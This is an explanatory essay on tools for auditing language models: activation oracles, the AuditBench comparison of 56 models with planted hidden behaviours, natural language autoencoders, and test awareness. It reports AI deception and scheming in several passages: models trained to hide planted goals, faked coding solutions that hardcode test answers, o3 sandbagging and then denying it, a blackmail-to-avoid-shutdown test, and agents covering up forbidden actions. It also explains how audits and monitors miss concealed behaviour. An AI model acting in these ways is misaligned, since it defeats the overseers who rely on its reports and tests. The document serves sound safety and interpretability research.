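Activation oracles are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a row of question marks in the oracle's prompt as placeholders, followed by an ordinary question. At each placeholder, early in the oracle's own computation, they added an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's activation h:

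h′ = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

The program scales v to the length of h before adding it. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the program adds (6, 8). This lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, or differences between two versions of a model, whatever their length.

The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about instructions the other model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive, and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Although this training included no activations from models with planted secrets, the oracle recovered the encoded instruction 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent for the best earlier method that read activations, and the secret word 21 percent of the time, against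 4 percent. Karvonen and colleagues also took models trained to give risky financial, medical or sporting advice and gave oracles the differences between their activations before and after that training. The oracles named the subject of the advice about as well as older interpretability methods did, and needed less tuning.

An oracle can give a correct answer without detecting anything about the model's own processing. Activations carry much of the surrounding text, so an oracle can sometimes reconstruct that text and infer the answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. For example, if an overseer asks whether the returns agent suspected a customer of fraud, the oracle might say yes because the customer's message looks suspicious, even though the agent never considered fraud. Secrets stored only in the weights make a better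 test because the oracle cannot get them from the text.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

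The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and use one extra tool, and it ended each audit by making ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
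| Writing the user's half, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given opening, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scoring is generous, since nine wrong guesses cost the auditor nothing. A real investigator with ten suspicions would have to check them all.

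Methods that used only text did best. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who generally had no access to activations before a model's release, as Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025. How much the tools that used activations helped depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents, with the milder training against confessing, the five tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models trained on example conversations with the same secrecy training, they made almost no difference. With the stricter secrecy training, which also penalised confessions directly, they made the agent slightly worse.

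Across all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2 percent of the time on the hardest, which were trained on example conversations. This difference matters for internalised skills because developers instil them by training on a model's successful runs, which are more like the example conversations than the documents.

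The auditing agents did not always guess correctly when they had good evidence. One planted behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. Sparse autoencoders found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders helped more with a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 attempts without extra tools, eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two text-only methods. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often ignored a useful tool or followed its false leads, so the low scores are partly due to the agents, and a more capable agent might learn more from the same activations.

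### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder puts activations into words without waiting for a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to produce h again. Training rewards both copies for raising

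similarity = cos(reconstructor(verbaliser(h)), h)

Here cos is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Nobody knows what an activation means, so nobody can tell the verbaliser. The hope is that describing the activation truthfully is the easiest way to pass on the information in it.

The texts became more informative as training went on. They revealed details such as a user's occupation when the model could infer them from the conversation. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method on a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In some runs, the model declined without mentioning any suspicion, but the verbaliser's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

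Anthropic also tried the method on the model that puts chocolate in recipes. This time the auditor could not see the training data, which removed the main weakness of the earlier game, where the winners could look for the documents. With the new tool, the auditor found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent when it had only other interpretability tools or none. It still failed more than five times out of six with the new tool, on a model with dozens of visible symptoms.

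### How a fluent description can be wrong

A text can earn the reward for reconstruction without being true. Two clerks who share a filing system could label every claim about broken glass "letter from a lawyer". If both know what the label means, they will retrieve the right file every time, but anyone else who reads it will learn something false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation while describing it wrongly. They compare the problem to people's reports about their own minds, which psychologists have found can differ from the processes that govern behaviour.

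*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the objection on 40 conversations. For each one, a model scored the true account of an activation against eight alternatives. The true account scored better in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described other activations. When the alternatives were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims, it scored better in only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. The texts therefore reliably identified which activation they came from but were a poor guide to which of their claims were correct.

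A high reconstruction score can hide the same weakness. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) rescales the score so that 0 means chance:

adjusted score = (similarity − chance similarity) / (1 − chance similarity)

If unrelated activations already have a similarity of 0.6, a similarity of 0.9 gives an adjusted score of 0.75. This single score covers the whole text, and a text with nine true claims and one false one might get it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore judges each claim separately.

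One verbaliser reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", and a reader could see that it did not. False claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch because there is no text to check them against. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the verbaliser's outputs instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm important findings by other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the output implies.

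More training does not reliably solve the problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the texts revealed knowledge the model had not expressed, showed that a hint had misled it, or exposed something it had silently made up. All their measures improved early in training, but some auditing results later got worse. They reduced false claims by changing the method in other ways, such as letting it draw on several layers and positions at once.

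The verbaliser also uses a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. An overseer therefore has to choose which moments of a long run to examine.

### Why behavioural tests leave gaps

A failed test does not show that a model lacks an ability, because elicitation may fail: the model may have the ability but not show it, even when the tester has chosen the right task. A successful test can show that the ability is present. Researchers have built models that show an ability only when a particular trigger appears in the input. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would miss that ability, however carefully she worked.

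Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. In a 2025 auditing game run by Jordan Taylor and others, auditors with access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not tell which ones were sandbagging.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual as well as worse. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to zero. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of prompts that differed in whether they suggested a test, and used the difference between their activations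 as a direction v. They then subtracted some multiple of v while the model worked:

h′ = h − α × v

With this change, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The true rate without suspicion could be higher, since the change only partly removed the suspicion. It could also be lower, because altering activations has side effects. In *AuditBench*, models that researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have.

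Anthropic's verbalisers suggest that Claude fairly often suspects a test without saying so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, 16 percent of the verbalisers' texts showed signs that it suspected a test, though it never said so. The figure was 26 percent on a standard set of programming problems and below 1 percent on real conversations. The low figure for real conversations makes it unlikely that the verbaliser mentions tests at random. But, as with activation oracles, it might be responding to text that looks artificial rather than to any suspicion in the model.

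The problem has grown since then. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Good behaviour in those tests is therefore weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, although the result does not prove that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

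### Complete explanations or useful tools

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to seek a full account of how a network works or to build tools and judge them by their results. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved from the first aim to the second. They were disappointed by how little the ambitious work, including their own, had achieved.

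The team's main example was sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 trying to get better reconstructions from fewer features, but could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more from practical tasks. The researchers had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The autoencoders remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. When the researchers already had a specific question, collecting examples and using a simpler method worked better. Nanda opened a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the case of Sonnet 4.5, in which a direction taken from one pair of prompts had outperformed sparse autoencoders.

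Google DeepMind calls the ambitious work one bet among several and does not say it should stop. It wants people to judge the work by what it helps them do. It also accepts that any practical task is only a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a lie detector that responds only to the thought "I should lie now" would do very well on a simple test but miss a careful liar.

The opening comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends the older ambition of a complete account of a large network. The commenter argues that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, least of all within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Both may be right about science in general, but neither point settles whether such an account is within reach.

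Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the compromise cannot last. If researchers judge tools for reading activations by the same results as cheaper methods that only use text, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it explains anything. In his view, natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a claim, and the claim may be invented. He wants researchers to "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." The results from *AuditBench* lend his worry some support. Ranking tools by AuditBench score alone would mean dropping most of the ones that read activations, which would leave auditors with few alternatives if models became better at hiding things in conversation.

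Lindsey gives that possibility as one reason the Anthropic team changed its priorities in December 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Agents have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. The team found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but has had more success with tools that turn activations into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

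Whether an overseer needs a full account of a model or only a partial tool depends on the task. To trace one failure, the overseer has to explain only one event, and a partial tool may be enough if several other checks support it. Listing everything a model can do would take something close to a full account, because a tool that finds most of the abilities does not show how many it has missed. This is a reason to keep some people working on a full account even if useful tools arrive sooner.

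### Planted objectives and unplanned know-how

Planted objectives are probably easier to find than what a model picks up in ordinary training. Researchers plant them in a short, separate round of training, which tends to change a small and readable part of the model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues expect behaviour that emerges more gradually to be more spread out, and Cywiński and colleagues say the same of secrets that arise during long training with many stages. The auditors also know that there is something to find, so they can't learn from these experiments when to stop looking, which they would have to decide when auditing an ordinary model.

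Concealment, however, makes these audits harder than finding most unplanned know-how, which is not hidden. Researchers trained these models not to confess. The returns agent's overseer would have to think of submitting a claim that mentions a lawyer, but she would not need to trick the agent into approving it.

A judge can also easily mark guesses about the planted items right or wrong, because each item is a word, a fact or a tendency that fits in one sentence. Know-how such as the household agent's extra skill may have no short description, and a judge would have to work out what the agent had learned before marking an auditor's account of it. Even the shop's 400-word returns procedure is more complicated than anything on *AuditBench*'s list of behaviours. Researchers could come closer to that complexity by training a model to follow a skill file with a dozen separate conditions, withholding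 the file from an auditor, and counting how many of the conditions the auditor recovers.
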